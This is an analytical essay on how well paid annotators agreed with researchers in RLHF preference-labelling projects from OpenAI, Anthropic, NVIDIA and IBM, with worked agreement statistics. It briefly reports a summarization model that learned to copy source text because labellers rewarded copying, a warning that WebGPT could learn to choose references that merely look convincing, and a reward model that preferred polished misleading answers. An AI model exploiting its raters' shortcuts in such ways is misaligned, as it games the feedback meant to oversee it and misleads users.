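Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts and news articles. For each prompt, an annotator saw four outputs and chose the best.

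The annotators were freelancers who worked through Scale AI. OpenAI gave them written instructions and about 100 examples of choices the authors had made. The instructions for Reddit posts consisted of four short points: a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that was not in the post.

Labelling had to be fast because the language model kept learning while people labelled its outputs. Scale AI's account of the project gives targets of under 30 minutes per task and about 5,000 labels an hour. On most projects, the company has several people work on each task and holds back a batch until it knows more about who labelled it. For OpenAI, it returned each label as soon as one person had given it. Ziegler and colleagues explain that some of a weak annotator's labels might already have gone into the reward model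 by the time Scale AI identified that person. The researchers often noticed a fall in quality only after a training run had finished.

Scale AI relied on hidden test items. A few trusted annotators labelled outputs from the original model, and an item became a test if nearly all of them chose the same answer. Freelancers who did badly on the tests lost access to the project. Scale AI acknowledged that these clear-cut items did not represent the whole queue. The tests also became easier to recognise during training, because they came from the original model while the other outputs came from the changing model. They measured agreement with the trusted annotators rather than with the researchers. As a partial safeguard, Scale AI had annotators relabel a small sample of the researchers' own items every day.

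On the descriptive-writing task, some annotators appear to have passed the tests by always picking the longest continuation, which was usually also the most vivid. Someone who did this would earn far more than someone who read carefully. Scale AI noticed that quality had dipped and that people were spending less time on each task, so it added tests in which the longest continuation was wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues checked two of the tasks by sampling 100 items that five annotators had already labelled and having two authors label each one.

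| How often two people chose the same output | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and an annotator | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and annotators, but the appendix lists them as the agreement between two annotators. The appendix is probably right, since it lists all the rates with their margins of error.

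On cheerful continuations, the annotators seem to have judged by the same standard as the authors, but less accurately. The formula for independent errors extends to four options if people who make a mistake are equally likely to choose any of the three wrong ones. It implies that the authors found the best continuation 78% of the time and the annotators 56%. At those rates, an author and an annotator would agree on 47% of items, close to the observed 44%.

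The same calculation fails for summaries. It implies that the authors were 77% accurate and the annotators 65%, so the two groups should have agreed with each other on 52% of items. They agreed on only 38%, a shortfall of more than twice its standard error. If both groups were looking for the same best summary, the rate of agreement between them should fall between the rates within each group, but it was lower than both. The annotators seem to have shared a standard that the authors did not hold.

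The hidden tests may have contributed to this, since they selected freelancers who agreed with Scale AI's trusted annotators. Chance may also have contributed, since the annotators' agreement with each other was only 8 points, or about one and a half standard errors, higher than their agreement with the authors.

### Models that learned to copy

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that many annotators were using the shortcut "if the summary copies, then select it". A sentence copied from a post is nearly always true to the post, so an annotator who looks for copying can work quickly.

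"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) reports that OpenAI's summarization model learned to copy from its source text. Before feedback training, about 4% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries came word for word from the post. After training on 60,000 human choices, 71% did, and on news articles the figure was 98%. Scale AI's annotators preferred the trained model's summary to the Reddit poster's own summary in 96% of cases, and preferred the post's first three sentences to the poster's summary in 97%. The paper disputes these judgments, describing the human-written summaries as accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

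The instructions were partly to blame, because they told annotators to penalise invented information and did not mention copying. The copying model did well by that standard. OpenAI's researchers checked 30 of its Reddit summaries and found 26 accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. An annotator who followed the instructions literally would often have chosen the same summary as one who took the shortcut, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone how many annotators were careless.

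Copying probably explains only part of the low agreement in the table. The researchers labelled only outputs from the original model, which rarely copied whole sentences, so the shortcut could have decided only some of those choices.

### Paid training and close supervision in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with larger models and a different way of working with annotators. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2019 project. The team first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few annotators, discussed the disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group.

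For OpenAI's 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues reported using about 80 contractors, hired through Upwork and two vendors, Scale AI and Lionbridge. Each annotator completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the annotator immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough went on to the main task. Stiennon and colleagues do not give the pass mark or say how long the training lasted.

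In the 2020 project, annotators compared two summaries instead of four. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then marked their preference on a nine-point confidence scale. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per comparison and collected the labels in large batches instead of during training.

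Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used these shared comparisons to spot weak annotators and to show people where they had disagreed with others. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video call. OpenAI kept good annotators throughout the project and dismissed the weakest. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

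### How closely annotators matched the researchers

The main result is that annotators agreed with researchers 77% ± 2 of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4 of the time. Each comparison was between two summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on human-written summaries but not yet on feedback. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons where either person had no preference, and such exclusions usually raise agreement.

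The annotators' 4-point lead over the researchers could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 4.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points behind to 13 points ahead.

The lead is harder to interpret because two annotators agreed with each other only 69% ± 2 of the time on the same type of comparison. If everyone had been trying to identify the same better summary and had made independent errors, annotators and researchers should have agreed about 71% of the time, between the rates within each group. They agreed more often than the members of either group agreed with each other. The rates may come from different comparisons, or the researchers may have checked more labels from the most active annotators, who could also have been the best. The 73% agreement among researchers may also be low by chance.

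The figures from a later project with Reddit posts are easier to reconcile. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), 17 annotators labelled ten posts during onboarding. They agreed with the authors' choices 81% of the time and with each other 70% of the time. If the authors were always right and the annotators made errors independently, annotators who were 81% accurate would agree with each other 69% of the time, close to the observed 70%. However, ten posts are too few for a precise estimate, and the authors may have chosen clear ones.

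### Difficulty and discussion

In 2020, annotators agreed with researchers from about 65% to about 85% of the time. Agreement was lowest when the weakest annotators judged the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same feedback-trained model. It was highest when the best annotators judged the easiest pairs, which included one summary by a model and one by a human.

The researchers' agreement with each other also varied, from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest. That 15-point range is almost four times the difference between annotators and researchers in the main result. If difficulty affected annotators equally, it would account for 15 of the 20 points between their lowest and highest rates, leaving 5 for differences in skill.

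The choice of items could easily reverse the result. Annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% ± 3 of the time across all the training data. Comparing this with the researchers' 80% on easy pairs would make the annotators seem 7 points worse.

Comparing summaries also became harder as the models improved. Two annotators agreed on 71% ± 3 of summary pairs from a 6.7-billion-parameter model without feedback training, but on only 60% ± 6 of pairs from the feedback-trained version, probably because the better model's summaries were closer in quality. A developer who tracked only agreement might wrongly conclude that the annotators were getting worse.

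One difficult pair of summaries covered a post by a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. The first summary included both the dresses and her troubles with the bridal party, but wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying dresses on. The second was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. The researchers picked this example to show how people weigh coverage against accuracy, so it is not typical, but it shows how careful annotators can disagree even when they notice the same flaws.

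Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons with each other. Much of their disagreement therefore came from problems that discussion could resolve, such as an overlooked detail or an unclear criterion, rather than from fixed differences in taste. The 95% is not a fair benchmark for annotators who work alone, because people who have discussed a comparison no longer label it independently, and one may defer to the other. The annotators' labels may not have been fully independent either, since they could discuss difficult comparisons in the chat room.

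### Combining labels and discarding them

If annotators' errors are mostly random, a majority vote should remove many of them. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on training comparisons that several people had labelled. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, compared with 77% for the majority label of three annotators.

Independent errors would produce a gain of about this size. Annotators also agreed with each other on 72% of the training data, which implies that each was right about 83% of the time. The researchers' accuracy must then also be about 83% to produce 72% agreement with the annotators. A majority of three is right when at least two of its members are, which has probability

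0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 ≈ 0.92.

The majority agrees with a researcher when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78.

The observed 77% is only a point lower. An analyst who assumed that the researchers were always right would instead put the annotators' accuracy at 72% and expect the majority label to match the researchers 81% of the time. The 4-point shortfall would then look like a sign of shared errors among the annotators, even though the researchers' own mistakes could explain nearly all of it.

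The improvement to 77% also suggests that annotators could usually detect some difference in quality even where they disagreed. If everyone had given the same answer on 44% of comparisons and chosen at random on the rest, two people would still have agreed 72% of the time, but a majority of three would have matched the researchers no more often than one annotator did. A majority vote cannot correct mistakes that most annotators make, however, and mistakes that the researchers also make would not show up in this test.

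OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison because it wanted as many comparisons as possible. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing annotators who agreed less often with others did not help either.

One reason may be that the reward model could average out random errors. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model's preferences matched the researchers' on 78% ± 4 of the pairs in the main comparison, about as often as an annotator's did, although it was trained on annotators' labels. Discarding labels also leaves less training data. In a separate test, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so a filter that discarded half the labels would have to improve quality enough to offset a similar loss.

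The filtering result applies only to a workforce that OpenAI had already screened. The worst annotators had failed the training or lost their jobs, so those who remained may have been too similar for another filter to matter. The reward model's accuracy also measured how well it predicted annotators' labels. If the annotators shared a bias, a model that learned it would score well, and filtering out some of them would not expose the bias.

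### Whether training closed the gap

The annotators seem to have judged summaries differently in 2020 than in 2019. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, puts the two projects on a roughly common scale. In 2019, kappa for Reddit summaries was 0.17 between authors and annotators and 0.48 between two authors. In 2020, on the fixed type of comparison, it was 0.54 between researchers and annotators and 0.46 between two researchers. The researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed, so the switch from four options to two probably does not explain why annotators agreed with researchers more in 2020.

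The annotators' habit of favoring copied text also seems to have disappeared. On the fixed type of comparison, the 2020 annotators chose the summary that copied more from the post 58% ± 1 of the time, compared with 62% ± 4 for the researchers. Simple extracts also did poorly when annotators scored summaries of Reddit posts, whereas the 2019 annotators had almost always preferred such extracts to human-written summaries.

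The models' behaviour is weaker evidence that the annotators had changed. The 2020 models did not end up copying nearly all of their text, but they had learned from human-written summaries before their feedback training. When Ziegler and colleagues first trained a 2019 model on human-written summaries too, it copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts, even though its feedback came from the 2019 annotators.

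For news articles, some of the 2019 disagreement may have been the researchers' mistake. OpenAI had treated annotators' preference for an article's first three sentences as a sign that they were judging the wrong thing. The 2020 annotators also preferred those sentences to the human-written summary, which came from the highlights on the news site. Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 cases, out of 143, where the preference was strongest. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgements were reasonable.

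Even if the annotators as a group had done better on Reddit posts, training might not have been the reason. OpenAI selected people for their agreement with researchers and then measured quality by that same agreement, so the average could rise even if no one learned anything, as it can when weaker annotators quit.

In 2019, annotators could earn more by taking shortcuts, even if they knew exactly what the researchers wanted. Hourly pay removed most of that incentive in 2020, and working in batches gave the researchers time to find bad labels before using them. The instructions changed too, and the new ones ranked capturing the essence of the post and writing clearly above accuracy. Given those instructions, some of the 2019 annotators might have made the choices the researchers wanted.

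Reviewers of the conference version, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), raised some of these problems. One asked whether OpenAI had tested its claim that collecting feedback in batches was better. Another wanted a clearer comparison with the 2019 project and doubted that a close relationship with annotators counted as a contribution.

One check in the 2020 project suggests that annotators' judgements did not change much once they had started the main task. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model not trained on feedback. Stiennon and colleagues tracked how often annotators preferred one kind to the other, and the rate stayed roughly constant. Individual annotators could still have become more accurate, because corrections in opposite directions would cancel out in that rate. But if training greatly changed what annotators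 valued, it probably did so during onboarding.

All the trainees labelled a shared set of comparisons, so OpenAI's researchers could have tested this directly by measuring each trainee's agreement with them at the beginning and end of training, including trainees who failed. They didn't publish those agreement rates or the share of trainees who passed.

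## Screened contractors and lightly filtered crowdworkers for chat assistants

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic moved from models that summarize text to models that answer almost any request. OpenAI continued to test contract annotators before relying on them, and reported agreement rates of 73% to 77%. Anthropic chose crowdworkers based on their writing, and they agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. Lighter screening may explain some of this gap, but the rates also come from different tasks and different pairs of people. Anthropic's models performed well despite the lower agreement.

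### OpenAI's screening test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contract annotators through Upwork and Scale AI. The annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged text that might be sensitive, ranked model answers, wrote their own answers to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers set soft pass marks of 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively. Those they chose received onboarding, detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. All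 19 who answered a voluntary survey said the instructions were clear, though about half the team did not reply.

The screened contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5 of the time. OpenAI also hired a held-out group to check whether InstructGPT would please people whose labels it was not trained on. This group came from the same vendors but took no screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% ± 1.3 of the time. The difference is probably too large to be chance.

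The two groups' agreement rates probably come from different kinds of comparison, so they don't show that screening made annotators worse. The held-out group produced no training data, so its rate presumably comes from evaluations, which included answers from much weaker models. Those pairs are easy to agree on. OpenAI's annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and two people who each picked InstructGPT at random 85% of the time would agree on about 75% of pairs. Most training comparisons were between answers from similar models. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

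An overall agreement rate is also a poor test of this screening, because OpenAI mainly wanted people who could recognise sensitive content. Such content appeared in about 7% of the reward model's training prompts, so if screening had raised agreement on those prompts from 60% to 80%, the overall rate would have risen by only 1.4 points. Both rates compare contractors with each other, so neither shows how closely the groups matched the researchers.

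Other results suggest that the annotators' preferences were not very idiosyncratic. The held-out group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. Ouyang and colleagues also split the screened annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group.

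### A paid trial and answers with references

For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum, quoting its sources. Ten annotators from Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI, most with at least an undergraduate degree, supplied the data. The five most active produced about half of it.

New annotators received a video and detailed instructions, then did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. OpenAI paid by the hour, and a comparison took about ten minutes on average. Annotators judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and did not have to verify the answer themselves. They then weighed this support against the answer's usefulness and clarity.

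The researchers labelled about 100 comparisons that every annotator also labelled. A researcher and an annotator agreed 74% of the time, and two annotators agreed 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other picked a winner. The formula for independent errors gives accuracies of about 84% for the annotators and 85% for the researchers. These estimates are rough because the formula does not allow for ties and the sample is small. Still, this comparison of researchers and annotators is better than InstructGPT's because both agreement rates come from the same task and use the same tie rule.

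These annotators' labels were close to the researchers' despite little initial training. But OpenAI also used the trial to select annotators and monitored their agreement afterwards, so the result doesn't show that a few hours of instruction are enough. The references may also have helped. Nakano and colleagues argue that checking whether references support a claim is easier and less noisy than checking whether the claim is true, but they warn that a model can learn to pick references that annotators find convincing.

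For one evaluation, the researchers hired new contractors who had not learned OpenAI's criteria, gave them minimal instructions and removed the references from WebGPT's answers. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. In a separate evaluation, annotators with detailed instructions preferred WebGPT's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time.

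### Why Anthropic did not select for agreement

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with it and saw two possible replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations they chose the more helpful and honest reply. When they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one.

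Anthropic began with American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "master" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They vetted Upwork workers in a similar way, and eventually had a select group of about 30 who regularly received high-priority tasks and could discuss difficult cases with the researchers on Slack. Anthropic also banned a few people for very poor work.

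The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge the replies well. Writing was also easy to spot-check. The researchers largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about as much value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Anthropic also had trouble measuring label quality. A fixed set of reference labels didn't suit the task, because every crowdworker wrote different conversations and the models changed often. Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review each other's choices, but people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the better reply was harder to identify. Selecting crowdworkers by those scores could have removed the people whose conversations were most useful.

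The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons and called this rate poor. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. The agreement rate also doesn't account for the fact that the crowdworkers had written the requests and knew what they wanted, while the researchers had to infer it.

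The labels were good enough to train a useful reward model. It chose the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic researchers had written earlier. Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training averaged out random errors, as it may have done in OpenAI's 2020 project.

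Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. This is weaker evidence of label quality than the 86% figure, because crowdworkers both labeled the training data and judged the final replies. Bai and colleagues caution that the result may not reflect performance on real tasks.

The crowdworkers also seem to have shared some errors. Anthropic told them to reward honesty, but they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In its three most confident mistakes on the 86% test, it scored a polished but misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. One misleading answer gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win, instead of 538. People wrote these test answers, which were unlike the model's training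 data, so the crowdworkers' labels may not have caused the mistakes.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Project | Who agreed with whom | What they judged | Ties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two screened contractors | Answers to varied requests | Allowed; effect on the rate not stated | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two unscreened contractors | Answers to varied requests | Allowed; effect on the rate not stated | 77.3% |
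| WebGPT | A researcher and a contractor | Answers with references | A tie against a pick counts as half | 74% |
| WebGPT | Two contractors | Answers with references | A tie against a pick counts as half | 73% |
| Anthropic | A researcher and a crowdworker | Replies in open-ended chats | Crowdworkers' weakest preferences removed | About 63% |

Both companies compared agreement rates between different kinds of annotators. Ouyang and colleagues compared their contractors' agreement with each other to the 73% agreement between two researchers in OpenAI's summarization project. Bai and colleagues called the agreement between their researchers and crowdworkers poor compared with both OpenAI projects, although InstructGPT's published rates are for agreement between contractors. Two contractors can agree often because they share a habit that researchers don't have, as seems to have happened with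 OpenAI's freelancers in 2019.

How close the two answers are in quality matters at least as much as who judges them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Two people with identical tastes who varied this much at random would agree with each other only 68% of the time. A 63% agreement rate between two people could therefore reflect close pairs as well as poor judgement.

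The gap can be smaller in data that has already been cleaned. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how well annotators' choices predicted a held-out annotator's choice. Strong preferences matched that choice only 3.7 points more often than weak ones, but the test included only items on which all the other annotators favoured the same answer.

Agreement also depends on how ties are handled. For *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both chose an image rather than a tie, they agreed 84% of the time. With ties counted as a third label, chance-corrected agreement among the three was 0.49. Anthropic's tie rule probably doesn't explain its low agreement rate, because removing the crowdworkers' weakest preferences should have raised agreement.

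### What 63% agreement implies

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, the agreement rates implied that researchers were right about 83% of the time. If Anthropic's researchers were equally accurate and the errors were independent, the formula gives

2 × 0.63 − 1 = (2 × 0.83 − 1)(2q − 1),

where q is the crowdworkers' accuracy. The left side is 0.26 and the first bracket is 0.66, so 2q − 1 is 0.39 and q is about 70%.

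The 83% is borrowed from an easier task, and other values fit the same agreement rate:

| Researchers' accuracy | Crowdworkers' accuracy | Two researchers would agree | Two crowdworkers would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 82% | 55% |
| 83% | 70% | 72% | 58% |
| 75% | 75% | 63% | 63% |

In the last row, the crowdworkers are as accurate as the researchers, and the low agreement comes entirely from hard items. Measuring agreement within each group on the same 320 comparisons would show which row is closest to the truth. Because of sampling error, the true agreement rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 68%. That would put the crowdworkers' accuracy between 62% and 77%, even if the researchers' 83% were exact.

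### What later projects disclose

Later projects have published agreement figures, but many of those figures describe the labels left after cleaning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example. It reported a weighted kappa of 0.890, far above what feedback labels usually reach. The released dataset has over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, whom NVIDIA recruited through Scale AI and the translation company Translated.

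NVIDIA collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the comparison if even those three differed too much. This produces high agreement from almost any labels. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three of them always match, so agreement among the best-matching three is 100%. NVIDIA's six-point scale and smaller panels weaken the effect, but its agreement score of 0.890 is still little indication of how often two of its annotators would agree before filtering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering contributed to the score, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

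The filter may also hide differences between groups of annotators. NVIDIA required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code, but had looser requirements for general questions. Kappa was nearly the same for all three, at 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions. The extra qualifications may have made no difference to agreement, they may have offset the difficulty of harder questions, or filtering may have removed differences in agreement between the groups.

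In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, annotators scored single answers. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor's automated checks and at least two human reviews of each annotation. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the HelpSteer2 data with the discarded labels included and converted the scores into preferences between answers. Kappa was 0.389, compared with 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, two from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

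Low agreement in these datasets does not mean most labels were careless. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while differences over length contributed to 38% and 44%. Discarding comparisons with high disagreement therefore removes differences of taste as well as mistakes, and leaves a dataset of unusually clear cases.

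Some projects report plain agreement rates. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time on which answer was more helpful. They all had some college education, and a quality-control department re-evaluated their work. The rate is close to Anthropic's, but Anthropic measured agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, not among crowdworkers. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples and contrasts this with a usual range of 60% to 75%. That range draws on both InstructGPT and Anthropic, so it mixes agreement among contractors with agreement between researchers and crowdworkers.

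Other developers describe their checks in more detail. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional annotators rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs of videos, discussed their conflicts and repeated the exercise until agreement stabilised. Hidden test items then made up 5% of the main task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead reports agreement between language models' labels and labels that people had verified, which rose when the models had human guidance.

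The agreement rates from HelpSteer, BeaverTails and TaP all compare annotators with one another. Even without filtering, they could not show whether contract annotators differed from the developer's own researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic could check for such a difference because their researchers had labelled some of the same items as the annotators.

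## IBM's internal and external annotators, 2024-2025

For about a year from May 2024, IBM had two groups of professional annotators write conversations with an AI system and correct its answers. Seven worked for IBM and 40 for an outside annotation company. The groups produced similar work in a pilot, but in the main phase the internal group's conversations were nearly twice as long and had more than twice as many corrected answers. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to the internal group's direct contact with the researchers. But the groups also differed in experience and pay, and the internal annotators reviewed both groups' work.

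### The task

IBM wanted conversations that would test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer based on those passages.

Both groups used a chat tool that Fadnis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) describe in *RAGAPHENE A RAG Annotation Platform with Human ENhancements and Edits*. At each turn, the annotator wrote a question, and the system returned several passages and a draft answer from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023. The annotator marked the passages as relevant or irrelevant, searched for any the system had missed, and could ask for a new draft. They then corrected anything unsupported, incomplete or awkward in the answer.

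According to IBM Research's *A benchmark for evaluating conversational RAG*, good questions were ones the system handled badly, and annotators discarded answers that contained no mistakes. The researchers therefore counted edited answers and distinct relevant passages as signs of quality. These counts measure how difficult a conversation was for the system, but not whether the annotator's corrections were right, so an annotator who needlessly reworded good answers would score well.

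Annotators in this study wrote conversations instead of choosing between two answers, as annotators do for a reward model. The study is still relevant to training data because IBM Research planned to train its Granite models on these conversations. Each annotator wrote different conversations, so there are no shared items for an adjusted comparison of their work.

### The two groups

Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years of annotation experience. Of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey, 16 had less than three years and four had five or more.

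The researchers talked to the internal annotators by email, Slack and video call, and could answer questions immediately. They had no direct contact with the external annotators. A representative of the annotation company met the researchers every week, relayed questions and received the answers in batches. The company could pass these answers on as it chose.

IBM paid its internal annotators by the hour. External annotators earned a fee for each accepted conversation and might have to redo a poor conversation without extra pay.

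### From the pilot to the main phase

In the pilot, both groups asked questions that were too easy. The researchers told both to ask harder questions that would draw on a wider range of passages. They also revised the instructions, added examples, and built hints and a final checklist into the tool. The internal group also had video meetings and a second small pilot, during which they received some comments in real time.

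| | Internal, pilot | External, pilot | Internal, main phase | External, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 53 | 33 | 127 | 491 |
| Turns per conversation | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Edited answers per conversation | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Distinct passages per conversation | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Edited answers per turn | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Distinct passages per turn | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

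The last two rows are the published averages divided by the number of turns. In the main phase, the internal group had 2.3 times as many edits and distinct passages per conversation as the external group, but only 1.3 times as many per turn. Most of the gap per conversation was therefore due to the internal group's longer conversations.

The instructions may have caused that difference. The internal annotators had to write at least six to nine turns per conversation, according to *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark IBM built from those conversations. The external company's quality team approved conversations averaging 4.2 turns, so its minimum was probably lower.

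Conversation length may also affect the figures per turn, because later questions are harder for the system. In one test by Katsis and colleagues, the search component's top five results included 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones. Longer conversations should therefore need more corrections per turn, whoever writes them. But length cannot explain the whole gap in edits. The internal conversations averaged 3.4 more turns. Even if the internal group had edited every answer in those extra turns, it would still have edited about 3.6 answers in the first 4.2 turns, compared with the external group's 3.0.

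The external group's unfiltered work was probably weaker than the table shows, because its company had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations and the table covers only the remaining 491. The internal group's figures are from before any rejections.

Internal annotators estimated that they spent an average of 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, and external annotators estimated 30 to 45. Dividing the midpoints of these ranges by each group's average number of turns per conversation gives about nine minutes per turn for both groups. The external annotators may therefore not have been rushing each turn, although they reported reading fewer passages. These survey estimates are rough, and the annotators may have been thinking of conversations longer or shorter than average.

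### What the reviewers accepted

Internal annotators then reviewed all 127 internal conversations and 251 of the external ones. They could correct answers and change which passages counted as relevant, but not rewrite questions. They accepted 110 of the internal conversations (87%) and 173 of the external ones (69%).

The external conversations had already passed one check, so the share of the original work that survived was much lower:

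(491 / 800) × (173 / 251) = 0.61 × 0.69 ≈ 42%.

The 42% estimate assumes that the 251 were typical of the 491, and that the 800 did not include second attempts at rejected conversations. IBM's reviewers might also have accepted some of the 309 that the company threw out. The figure is therefore an estimate of the whole process's usable output, not a score for the external annotators.

Reviewers' acceptance was a fairly loose standard. Katsis and colleagues report that reviewers repaired 31% of the answers in the internal group's conversations. Reviewers also accepted 53 of 75 conversations (71%) generated by a language model, a slightly higher rate than the external group's. But these conversations averaged only about 0.8 distinct passages per turn before review, less than half the external group's figure.

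The reviewers may also have favoured their own group's work. Even without names, a conversation's length would often have revealed which group wrote it. Rosenthal and colleagues checked for bias using automatic comments that flagged problems such as too few distinct passages or too few edits. Of the external conversations that reviewers rejected, 74% had at least one such comment, which suggests that many rejections had an objective basis. However, 60% of the conversations they accepted also had at least one.

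Those percentages imply that reviewers rejected about 36% of the flagged external conversations and 23% of the unflagged ones. Even the 23% is well above the 13% rejection rate for all internal conversations, flagged or not. Software cannot easily detect an incoherent conversation, so the reviewers may have found real faults that it missed. They may also have been stricter with external annotators. It would help separate these explanations if people from neither group reviewed a mixed set of conversations of equal length.

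### Experience, pay or feedback

The timing of the internal group's advantage points to feedback and incentives more than to prior skill. In the pilot, the two groups drew on about the same number of distinct passages per turn, and the gap appeared only after the researchers had given feedback. If the internal group's greater experience alone explained the gap, it should have appeared in the pilot too, because years of experience did not change between the two phases. The amount of direct feedback did change, and the new demand for harder conversations made the difference in pay matter more.

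It does not prove that skill was unimportant. The pilot conversations were easy, and an easy task can hide differences in ability. Experienced annotators may also be quicker to act on feedback. The pilot was small, and the groups were not quite level in it. The internal group edited 41% of answers and the external group 28%, a larger relative gap than in the main phase. The evidence that the groups started level comes mainly from the passages.

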